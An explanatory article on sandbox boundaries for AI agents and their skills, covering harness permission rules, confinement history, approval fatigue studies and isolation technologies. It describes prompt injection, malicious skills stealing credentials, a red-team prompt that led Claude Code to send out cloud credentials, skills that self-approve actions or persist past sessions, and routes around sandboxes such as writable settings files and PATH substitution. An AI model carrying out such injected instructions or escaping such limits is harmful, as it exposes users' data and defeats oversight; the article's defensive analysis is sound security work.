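# Sandbox boundaries for AI agent code that is authorised but not trusted

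## Agents, skills and the idea of a sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach while it runs. Someone can run a program in a sandbox without first confirming that it is safe, because the limit holds whether the program works as intended, contains a mistake or is hostile. This limit, called the sandbox boundary, applies to a process (a running program) and every process it starts, and determines which files, network destinations and devices they can use.

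AI agents have given sandboxes a new use. An agent runs a lot of code that nobody has read in full, including commands a language model has just written, scripts that run when a software package is installed, and add-ons written by strangers. The person in charge has in some sense permitted all of this code, but permission does not imply trust. The sandbox boundary exists for code that is permitted but not trusted.

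### How an agent runs code

People apply the word "agent" to quite different systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a fixed set of arguments and can, for example, write a file, search the web or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The definition covers coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, as well as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025 that works across its user's files, email and calendar.

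The model executes nothing. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, stress that the model only proposes the call. Another program, the harness, carries it out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses that term for the layer around the model that provides the tools and manages the text the model receives. The harness also applies the permission rules. On a laptop, one turn of the loop usually goes like this:

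1. The harness sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, for instance a shell command.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules and, if they require it, asks a person.
4. The harness has the operating system start a process that runs the command.
5. The harness adds the output to the conversation and returns to step 1, until the model gives an answer with no tool call in it.

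In an example from Anthropic, a user types one short sentence asking Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The agent may then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

Step 4 matters most for security. An operating system decides what a process may do largely based on the account it runs under, and a new process normally receives the account of the process that started it. When someone starts a harness on their own laptop, the harness, the commands it launches and any programs those commands launch therefore all run under that person's account. Access that a process has merely because of its account, without anyone granting it for the task, is called ambient authority. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains that Codex by default runs with all the permissions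 of a real user. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code can run any command its user could run.

A sandbox changes step 4 so that the operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, which its child processes inherit just as they would otherwise inherit full access. In the hosted service that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI forwards the commands to a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and restricted network access, so they never run on the user's machine. OpenAI also offers a version in which the developer's own code runs the model's commands on a local machine. For this version, OpenAI's *Local shell* advises developers always to sandbox execution or to filter commands through strict allow and deny lists before running them.

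### What a skill contains and how it arrives

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open specification, which several other agent tools now support. Agent Skills' official *Specification* requires only a directory containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and says what it does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The directory may also hold executable scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

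Agents load these parts in stages. At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and description of each skill, which take up about a hundred tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). If a task seems to match a description, the model reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens supporting files only as the task requires. Destefanis notes that scripts normally run without entering the model's context (the text available to it), and only their output comes back. This saves tokens, but it also means that a model can run a script it has never read.

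Researchers disagree on whether a skill is itself a program. Pirch and colleagues call it a misconception that a skill lays down a precise workflow. They argue that skills generally cannot be executed, that the model picks the tools at run time, and that the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a callable module with a condition for when it applies, a policy that selects actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface. The policy may be prose, code, a learned controller or a mixture. The dispute matters little for the design of a boundary, since prose instructions and bundled scripts both lead to processes running on some machine.

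Skills reach that machine by several routes, some of which involve no deliberate installation. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* lists the routes for Claude Code. Users can save skills in their home directory, plugins can include them, and an organisation's administrators can place them on every employee's machine. A code repository can also contain skills, which anyone who downloads the project receives. Claude Code also downloads the skills that a user has enabled in their online account, checks for changes about every ten minutes during work, and updates the running session when it finds any. OpenClaw and similar agents can install third-party skills from a marketplace by themselves, and Pirch and colleagues put the number on offer at over a million.

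A skill's header can also affect permissions. An experimental field in the specification lists tools that the skill is pre-approved to use. In Claude Code, the listed tools run without a prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, and the approval lapses with the user's next message. Tools not on the list remain available. Anthropic warns that a skill can use this field to give itself broad tool access, and recommends reviewing the field in any repository before starting Claude Code there. SKILL.md may also contain a command, chosen by the skill's author rather than the model, that Claude Code runs to insert its output before the model sees the text.

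### Who permits the code and who can vouch for it

Four parties affect what code an agent runs. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent and decides what it may run. The user gives the agent its tasks. On a personal laptop, the operator and user are usually the same person, while in a company the IT department may be the operator and an accountant the user. The author writes the skill, script or package. The model composes commands and determines when the author's code runs.

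When an operator approves a skill, its code is authorised, meaning that the operator has decided it may run, but nobody is in a position to vouch for it. The operator may have read the description and perhaps skimmed the instructions, while the user sees only the results. An honest author knows the script but not the machine it will run on, and may have built it on packages that other people maintain and change. An author who is dishonest knows exactly what the script does but has no reason to say so. The model may not have seen the script, and nobody has tested the commands the model writes on the spot. Code is untrusted in this sense when nobody has established how it behaves, even if nobody means harm.

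Destefanis recommends treating a third-party skill as a software dependency and inspecting its instructions, scripts, referenced files and web addresses before use, because the agent will act on them with whatever permissions it holds. But he adds that a skill can receive new instructions from outside content it fetches, and that this content can change after the inspection.

### Confinement before agents

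Computer scientists took up the problem of useful but untrusted programs half a century ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Hook (2007), in a set of lecture slides on the paper titled *Confinement*, describes a simple leak in which a service with memory can collect a customer's data and hand it over when the service's owner calls it. Ordinary access control does not prevent this, because the customer gave the service the data on purpose.

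One answer is total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program. Campbell's lecture summary, *The Confinement Problem*, describes this as impractical and gives a second principle, transitivity, which lets a confined program call an unconfined one only if the unconfined program is trusted. Modern sandboxes follow this principle when they keep every child process inside the parent's boundary.

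Two years after Lampson's note, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for secure systems. The most relevant to sandboxes is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Ambient authority violates this principle because a currency converter and a backup program get the same access if the same person starts them. Pirch and colleagues apply the principle to agents, arguing that a weather skill should not need private emails and a spreadsheet skill should not need an unrestricted shell.

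The web made the problem common in the 1990s. Browsers passed downloaded documents to helper programs, such as PostScript viewers, which ran with the user's full access even though the documents came from strangers. In 1996, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented Janus, a tool that intercepted a helper program's requests to the operating system and blocked those that a set policy did not allow. Browsers also ran Java applets, small programs that arrived with a web page. By default, an applet from the web ran in a sandbox that denied it access to local files and let it connect only to the server it came from.

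### What agents change

An agent's operator often cannot work out in advance what the agent's code will need, because the model chooses that code at run time. This is easier for a document viewer, which is the same program every time it starts. Wiesen ran into the difficulty with agents when he built the Windows sandbox for Codex. Codex runs shells, version control, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the model picks. AppContainer, Windows' native application sandbox, suits a program that can declare up front exactly what it will access. Wiesen judged it strong but made for a much narrower class of work, so he built a sandbox out of other Windows mechanisms.

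The text that an agent reads can also influence the choice. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, web pages, files and the output of earlier commands as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in material that the agent will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the machine. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context, so one tool's output can affect later tool calls. The instructions given to these agents usually include warnings against injection, but nothing outside the model enforces the warnings, and later text can override them.

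Pirch and colleagues conclude that making models resistant to such manipulation seems infeasible in the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as a completely untrusted component. They base this conclusion on the volume of published attacks, which supports it but falls well short of proving it. Treating the model as untrusted is sound design even if their forecast is too pessimistic. An operating system protects its files whether or not a user has fallen for a fraudulent email, and an agent's limits should likewise hold whatever text led the model to issue a command. The same limits also guard against mistakes that involve no attack, such as the model getting a file path wrong.

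### The invoice skill

The example from here on is an accountant who runs an agent on a laptop and has installed a third-party skill that summarises invoices. The skill's script reads 24 invoices in several currencies from one folder, fetches exchange rates from one public website and writes one spreadsheet. The accountant is both operator and user, a stranger wrote the skill, and the model selects and invokes it when the accountant asks for the quarter's totals. The job is ordinary; Xu and colleagues illustrate their own system with a spreadsheet built from live data.

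The table compares what the skill needs with what its script could reach if it ran without a sandbox, as an ordinary process under the accountant's user account.

| Kind of access | What the skill needs | What the account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The 24 invoices, the skill's own files, and the software that runs its script | Every file the accountant can open, including other clients' records, stored mail and browser data |
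| Writing files | One spreadsheet and some temporary space | Every file the accountant can change or delete, including the invoices, the agent's settings and other skills |
| Network | One website, and the means to look up its address | Almost any internet address, other machines on the office network, and services on the laptop itself |
| Credentials | None, since the website asks for no login | Passwords, keys and login tokens in any place the account can read |
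| Devices and local programs | None | Printers, attached drives, and local programs that accept commands from the account |

The right-hand column varies by machine. Some operating systems require separate permission before a program can use the camera or open certain folders, and a careful accountant keeps few passwords in plain files. But much of the column still applies on most laptops. In a campaign named ClawHavoc, which Jiang and colleagues use as a case study, malicious skills on an agent marketplace stole cryptocurrency wallets, browser credentials and API keys (secret strings that identify a customer to an online service). A skill written without malice has the same access. If the cleanup step in its script has the wrong folder name, it can delete the invoices it was only supposed to read.

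## Why permission to run code does not limit what the code does

When the accountant approved the invoice skill, its script's access did not change, because the operating system holds no record of what the accountant meant to allow. The argument behind this has four premises:

1. An approval attaches to a label, which may be the name of a program, a command line or a skill.
2. The effects of running the code depend on the code itself, its inputs and the other software it loads at the time.
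3. The approver cannot in general foresee those effects.
4. The process that runs the code holds the ambient authority of its account.

If these premises hold, approval determines whether code runs, and the resources its process can reach limit what it can do. Most objections propose a better way of approving code, such as reading it or asking more questions. Several of these proposals reduce risk considerably, but they don't change what the process can reach.

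### What an approval covers

A harness can only apply an approval that it can compare with a tool call. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule that lets shell commands matching a pattern run without a prompt. The rule Bash(python:*), for example, covers any command that starts the Python interpreter. The interpreter runs whatever program the command names, so a user who adds this rule has approved any Python program.

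Rules like this are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. About 5% of users had approved all shell commands, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to approving everything. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore given standing approval to arbitrary code. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures do not measure how often a harmful command ran under such a rule.

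Installing a skill also gives standing approval. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, contrast an installed skill with a prompt, which covers only one request. The skill stays in effect until the user removes it, and may lead to actions in later tasks that the user no longer expects.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what the user sees and what the user grants. The user sees a description and perhaps the current instructions, but grants permission for every action available to the agent in all future sessions. This permission is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content, so it still applies if the skill's author rewrites the content after installation.

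That account fits some agents better than others, because many harnesses keep asking about individual commands after a skill is installed. But *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv et al., 2026) points out that a skill's shell command runs without a further prompt if the user has already given that command an "always allow" rule. If the accountant set such a rule for Python during another job, it also covers the invoice script.

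### Asking more often

An operator could drop the standing approvals and have the harness ask about every command. Claude Code originally worked much like this, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the permission prompts. Anthropic's August announcement gives a newer figure of 97%. The company attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

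The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that users approve commands inattentively. If 93 prompts in 100 concern harmless commands, an attentive person would approve the same 93. The rate also does not show how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. The comparison is loose, though, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

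Anthropic also ran a controlled study, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

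The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers had little to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people are on their own machines. Anthropic also published the result while promoting a replacement for human approval. Even so, the study gives little reason to think more prompts would help.

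### Having a second model review requests

In the replacement, called auto mode, a second model (the classifier) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, making it a much better approver than the testers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because commands covered by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier.

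The classifier still lets some harmful actions through. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

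A reviewer that judges actions against the user's wishes is less likely to catch a harmful instruction that the user has passed on unknowingly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences look for departures from what the user asked, and here the user had asked for this step. The company concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

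### Reading the code first

Suppose the accountant approves a command that runs the invoice script on a particular folder. That approval covers every later run of the same command line, even though the effects can differ. Next month, the folder might hold an invoice with a missing currency, the website might return an error page, or a new version of a spreadsheet package might be installed.

It is worth reading a short script before approving it, for example to check that it contains no code that deletes files. However, the script probably loads much longer packages, which load others, and the check applies only to the versions present that day. An operator can pin locally installed software to an exact release so that it does not change unnoticed. Anthropic notes that pinning does not work for a tool that runs on someone else's server, since its behaviour can change at any time after approval.

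Pinning a skill does not make its behaviour consistent either, since a model may carry out the same instructions differently from one run to the next. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a script lists the files that nobody has updated for a year, and the skill's instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. The agent's interpretation of "unused" in that run determines which files it removes, so a reviewer could not predict the result from the script or the instructions.

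Wen and colleagues built a classroom exercise around this difficulty and used it in two cybersecurity courses in spring 2026. Students reviewed three skills, each with a harmless script but risky instructions or settings. One skill added reminders to its own SKILL.md file, where they could act as instructions in later sessions. Another told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved, and the third kept the agent running after the session ended. Students wrote a recommendation for each skill, ran a security scanner on the skill, then revised the recommendation.

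The students already knew how to review code, and when they found nothing wrong in a script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. Before the exercise, only one of the 11 students who answered the surveys mentioned checking a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six wrote that auditing a skill also means checking how the agent behaves. This was a small pilot with one instructor. Half of the 22 enrolled students answered the surveys, which measured their confidence rather than their ability to judge a new skill. Still, the pilot shows that people trained in code review can check a skill's scripts and overlook its instructions.

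### Scanning the code

If people miss things, an operator might have a program inspect the code instead. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1951, limits what such a program can achieve. No program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, such as deleting an invoice at some point. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack.

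The proof assumes that a scanner can always tell correctly whether a program will delete an invoice, and derives a contradiction. For any program A, we can write a new program that first simulates A without letting it touch real files, and then deletes an invoice. The new program deletes the invoice only if A finishes, so running the scanner on it would tell us whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can determine this for every A, so the perfect scanner cannot exist.

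The theorem rules out a scanner that is right about every program. It does not prevent a person or a tool from establishing that a particular script is safe, or rule out a scanner that errs only on the side of caution by rejecting everything it cannot clear. An operator needs to know how many mistakes a real scanner makes.

Gandhi and colleagues measured this for their own scanner, which examines both a skill's code and its instructions. On a benchmark of 5,520 labelled skills, it caught 95.05% of the skills it should have flagged and raised false alarms on 7.06% of the rest. The benchmark consists mainly of deliberately malicious skills, so it is a weaker guide to accidental flaws. On a smaller set of 556 cases, a rival scanner, SkillSieve, had a false-alarm rate of 0.60% but caught only 55.38% of the problem skills. A scanner that catches 95% of bad skills would help a marketplace sort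 through thousands of submissions, but about one in twenty bad skills would still get through. Once the accountant ran one of these, its script would have the same access as any other skill's.

A sandbox can restrict a program without predicting what it will do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) distinguishes tools that analyse a program's possible executions in advance from mechanisms that monitor a single execution as it happens. A monitor has less information, because it cannot see what the program would do next, but its task is much easier. When the invoice script tries to open the browser's password file, the sandbox only has to check whether that file is on the permitted list.

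### From approval to reach

A skill's header has an optional field for listing the tools the skill needs, but this field is a poor way for an operator to limit the skill to those tools. Li and colleagues found that the specification has no rules for enforcing the field, and that products treat it differently. Claude Code uses it only to pre-approve tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it.

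Strictly enforcing a skill's list of tools would not solve the problem either, because the list restricts which tools the model may call but not what a called program can reach. If the invoice skill declares the shell as its only tool, and the harness refuses all others, the script can still use the shell to do whatever the accountant's account permits.

A short formula captures the relation between approval and reach. Let *a* be an approved action and *p* the process that carries it out, together with its child processes. Let effects(*a*) be the set of resources that the action actually uses and R(*p*) the set that the process can reach. Each entry in these sets is a resource with a kind of access, such as reading a certain file or connecting to a certain website. Then:

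effects(*a*) ⊆ R(*p*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The relation holds for any version of the code, any input and any choice the model makes, because a process cannot use a resource it cannot reach. This is close to true by definition, but the formula is useful because it separates measures that affect whether *p* starts, such as approval, code review, scanning and a second model, from boundaries, which are the only measures that shrink R(*p*). "Boundary" here includes a separate user account with few permissions, since the operating system enforces that limit whatever the code does.

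The relation holds only if R(*p*) also includes anything other programs will do at the process's request. If the script can change the agent's settings or send commands to a more powerful program on the host, it can act through the agent or that program and do more than the sandbox's list of permitted files would allow.

Without a sandbox, R(*p*) for the invoice skill is everything the accountant's account can reach. If the accountant added a boundary that allowed only the access the job needs, the approval would not change. The table shows how four possible runs of the approved script would turn out with and without that boundary.

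| What the script tries to do | Without a boundary | With the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices, fetch the rates and write the spreadsheet | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete the invoices because a cleanup step has the wrong folder name | Succeeds, and the invoices are gone | Fails, because the invoices are read-only |
| Read saved browser logins after an update to one of its packages | Succeeds | Fails, because the file is out of reach |
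| Write wrong totals because it has misread a currency | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The boundary limits which resources a mistake or an attack can affect. It does not make the script correct, and the last row involves only resources that the job requires.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority also causes trouble when no code is malicious or faulty. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines. Staff had given the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

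The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the staff gave the compiler extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and mixed up their powers.

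His preferred remedy was a capability, a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

Like the compiler, an agent's code often acts with the user's authority while taking names and instructions from documents that other people wrote. If the invoice script named its spreadsheet after the supplier on the first invoice, a supplier could influence which of the accountant's files the script overwrites, even though the accountant approved the script and the supplier has no access to the laptop. The boundary in the example prevents this because it permits only one output file.

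Hardy notes that the statistics file also needed protection, since a user could have named it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had to write to that file to do its job, so any workable boundary would have had to allow it. A list of permitted files cannot distinguish proper from improper use of a file the program needs.

### Unauthorised actions inside the boundary

The same gap appears when an agent uses more than one skill. Suppose the accountant has approved a second skill, which emails the reports in a shared folder to every client each Friday. The invoice skill saves its spreadsheet to that folder. Both skills do what the accountant approved, and both use only files and network destinations that their boundaries allow. But on Friday the second skill sends every client the other clients' figures, which the accountant never authorised.

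Gandhi and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that approving skills individually does not by itself authorise all transfers of data between them. They treat a transfer that goes beyond the user's instructions or explicit approvals as unauthorised, even if every step complies with the permission settings and the sandbox. This matches ordinary practice. For example, an employee with access to both the payroll and the company newsletter does not automatically have permission to print payroll data in the newsletter.

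The researchers ran their scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, to see whether such combinations occur in practice. They found only two and confirmed both with working demonstrations. One linked a skill that retrieves conversation history to another that sends Slack messages. The other could disclose an access token through a feed monitor and a login-diagnosis skill. The actual risk depends on which skills a person installs together, and people may pick skills from different authors that nobody has reviewed together.

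Authorisation therefore establishes whether someone with the right to decide wants an action to happen, while a boundary determines whether it can happen. Some products have separate settings for the two. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode for Codex, which determines what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. An operator can change one without the other, for instance by letting Codex run without ever asking while the sandbox confines it to reading files.

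This separation affects what a reviewer sees. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent instead of the user, but that agent examines only actions that need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Actions that stay inside the sandbox proceed without extra review. If one skill wrote client data to a file in the workspace and another skill read it, neither step would normally be reviewed. Sending the file to a new network destination would be reviewed if the operator had left network access off.

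## What a boundary encloses and what enforces it

Saying that an agent "runs in a sandbox" doesn't specify which processes are inside the boundary, which of their operations the sandbox checks, or who can change the rules. A mistake in any of these can undo the protection. If the accountant's boundary encloses the invoice script but not the installer that fetched its packages, the installer's code runs with the account's full permissions. If the sandbox checks file access but not network connections, the script can send the invoices anywhere. And if the script can edit the file that holds the rules, it may be able to remove the limits on its next run.

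### Checking every operation

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every protected resource. A sandbox that checks nine of the ten routes to a file will stop many accidents, but hostile code can use the tenth. Pirch and colleagues name three gaps that would defeat an agent's sandbox: a route to an unrestricted shell, a helper tool that runs outside it, and an unfiltered communication channel.

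An operating system is well placed to check whenever an ordinary program opens a file, connects to the network or uses a device, because the program must do so through a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). A harness has no single point where it can check every action, since one skill may open a file with one program and the next skill with another. Pirch and colleagues add that a skill able to alter the PATH, the list of directories in which the system looks for programs, can substitute its own program for a trusted one, so that the harness approves the trusted program's name but the substitute runs.

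Some limits on agents are only requests. An instruction in the prompt to stay out of the mail folder works only as long as the model follows it. An environment variable (a named setting that a process receives when it starts) can configure programs to send their traffic through a filtering proxy, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. The operating system can enforce the setting by blocking every other route.

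Permission rules are more reliable than prompts because the harness applies them whatever the model writes. But they only determine whether a command can start. The operating system enforces the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* for as long as the command runs.

### Child processes

The invoice script may start a file converter, which may start another program. Both inherit the script's restrictions, because the kernel attaches restrictions to each process and passes them on to any process started from it.

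A process inherits its access from its parent, but a program can also get work done through a process that is not its child. When a script asks Docker's background service to start a container, the new process is a child of the service and inherits the service's access. When Pirch and colleagues built a monitor for their tests, they had to track Docker's activity separately because following the agent's child processes was not enough.

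Windows has a similar way around the sandbox. A Linux program running under Windows Subsystem for Linux can launch a Windows program by sending a request to the Windows host over a local socket. Claude Code's sandbox blocks that socket, so sandboxed commands cannot launch Windows programs.

### Who can change the rules

On a personal laptop, the accountant sets the rules. In a company, an administrator may want to stop employees from loosening them, which Claude Code only partly allows. According to Anthropic, a central on/off setting overrides an employee's own, but Claude Code merges lists from every source, so employees can add entries. Administrators can lock the lists of readable paths and permitted network domains, but the documentation describes no lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, which employees can always extend.

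When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the normal permission process. An administrator can disable these retries.

Confined code should not be able to change the rules that confine it, but a writable settings file can let it do so. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a sandboxed session with write access to Claude Code's configuration could add commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's tool for confining a whole session blocks some of these writes automatically, but the operator has to block the rest.

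### Around each shell command

The sandbox built into Claude Code encloses each shell command and its child processes. Three things that matter for security stay outside:

- **The harness's own file tools.** These read and edit files from within the Claude Code process, and permission rules govern them instead of the sandbox.
- **Tool servers.** These programs offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Servers on the user's machine run there without restriction.
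- **Hooks.** These are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for instance after every edit. They too run unrestricted.

Claude Code's file tools and its shell can both reach the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other, according to the University of Vermont's guidance. Suppose the accountant uses a sandbox setting to block access to the browser's password file. The invoice script cannot open it, but a manipulated model might still read it with the harness's file tool. A permission rule against reading the file would block both the script and the file tool, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

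Tool servers are a larger gap, since a stranger may have written them and their code has the account's full access. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. The sandbox's rules can still be tight, because the harness runs outside it and commands don't have to share the access the harness needs to its own settings and the model provider.

### Around one skill

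A boundary around each skill would let a weather skill and an email skill have different limits. IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw, comes close by confining individual tools. When the model calls a tool directly, IronClaw runs it in a WebAssembly runtime, a program that executes other code in isolation. The tool can reach only files in the workspace and contact only web addresses on an allow-list. Tools that the agent reaches through an MCP server do not run in this runtime. An operator can confine such a server separately, for example with Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime.

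Skills written in prose are harder to enclose because they have no process of their own. The model carries out their instructions with the harness's general tools. A boundary around a skill's scripts therefore does not cover what the model does on the skill's behalf, unless the harness also restricts those tools while the skill is in use.

### Around the whole agent

Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. The agent's configuration is part of the container's image, the fixed template from which the container starts, so the agent cannot reconfigure itself. A gateway filters the agent's network connections and its traffic with the model, and keeps credentials out of its reach. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can likewise enclose all of Claude Code, including the file tools, local tool servers and hooks.

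A hosted model runs outside even this wider boundary. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. The boundary must also allow all the access the agent itself needs. Claude Code must be able to write to its own configuration directory and connect to its provider, so any script inside the same boundary can do both too.

An operator can combine the two placements by running the shell sandbox inside a container, but this can weaken the sandbox. In a container without special privileges, Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs a weaker mode, which Anthropic's *Sandboxing* recommends only where something else provides the isolation.

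Pirch and colleagues' tests show the effect of boundary placement. They tried 16 attacks on each of four agents, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Eleven succeeded against NemoClaw and seven against IronClaw, though four attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the relevant features.

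Five of the attacks targeted resources that a sandbox should protect, such as credentials and the agent's own code. NemoClaw stopped four of these, and its gateway also blocked a fetch from an arbitrary web address. But all five attacks on the separation between users, sessions and skills succeeded against NemoClaw, because a boundary around the whole agent does not separate what is inside it. IronClaw also stopped four of the five sandbox attacks, but failed to stop a change to its configuration. The web fetch also succeeded on IronClaw, despite the allow-list for its tools. Nanobot, a minimal agent tested with its optional Linux sandbox on, stopped all five sandbox attacks.

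These totals are not a ranking. The researchers picked attacks to probe particular mechanisms, and used recommended settings that a careful operator could tighten.

### Five technologies and what they share with the host

Any of the technologies below can stop an accident such as the invoice script's faulty cleanup step, if the rules are right. They differ more in how well they withstand code that attacks the boundary itself, because a flaw in a component the sandbox shares with the host can let that code escape.

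WebAssembly is an instruction format first designed for web browsers. A program compiled to it runs inside another program, the runtime, and can address only the memory that the runtime assigns to it. It cannot make system calls and can reach the outside world only through functions that the runtime gives it, so it cannot open a file unless one of those functions opens files. This allows very narrow limits, but only for code compiled to WebAssembly, which excludes most ordinary shell commands and many existing packages.

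**Process sandboxes.** Here the code runs as a normal process and the host's kernel refuses some of its requests. On macOS, Seatbelt checks operations against a profile of rules attached to the process. Linux has several mechanisms that developers often combine:

- Bubblewrap uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. A directory that the operator leaves out of that view does not exist for the process.
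- Landlock lets a process give up access to files, and on newer kernels to some network operations. The process cannot take the access back, and its children inherit the loss.
- Seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It can forbid a whole type of call but cannot judge a file name, because the filter receives only the memory address where the name is stored.

**Containers.** A container uses the same Linux features and adds its own file system, usually with limits on memory and processor time. A container runtime such as runc sets this up and starts the program, which then makes its system calls to the host's kernel.

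Google's gVisor places a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process and handles the program's system calls, using a much smaller set of system calls to the host kernel. Some programs fail under gVisor because they need kernel features the Sentry does not provide.

A **microVM** is a virtual machine with only a few virtual devices, which lets it start quickly. It runs its own "guest" kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep that kernel apart from the host's. A program called a virtual machine monitor, such as Amazon's Firecracker, supplies the virtual disk and network card. Someone who compromises the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but still has to escape it to reach the host.

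| Technology | Shared with the host | What must be free of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly runtime | Usually the process that contains the runtime, and the kernel | The runtime and every function passed to the confined code |
| Process sandbox | The kernel and whatever files the rules expose | The kernel, including all code that permitted system calls can reach |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the runtime that sets up the container |
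| gVisor | The kernel, through a restricted set of calls | The Sentry; past it, an attacker still faces the restricted calls |
| MicroVM | The processor and the kernel's virtualisation support | The virtual machine monitor, the virtualisation support and the processor |

The table orders boundaries from most shared to least shared, which is not strictly their order of strength. For example, a WebAssembly program that can call only two harmless functions has far less to attack than a container that can make hundreds of system calls.

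### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, a product from the container company Docker, runs each coding agent in its own microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers:

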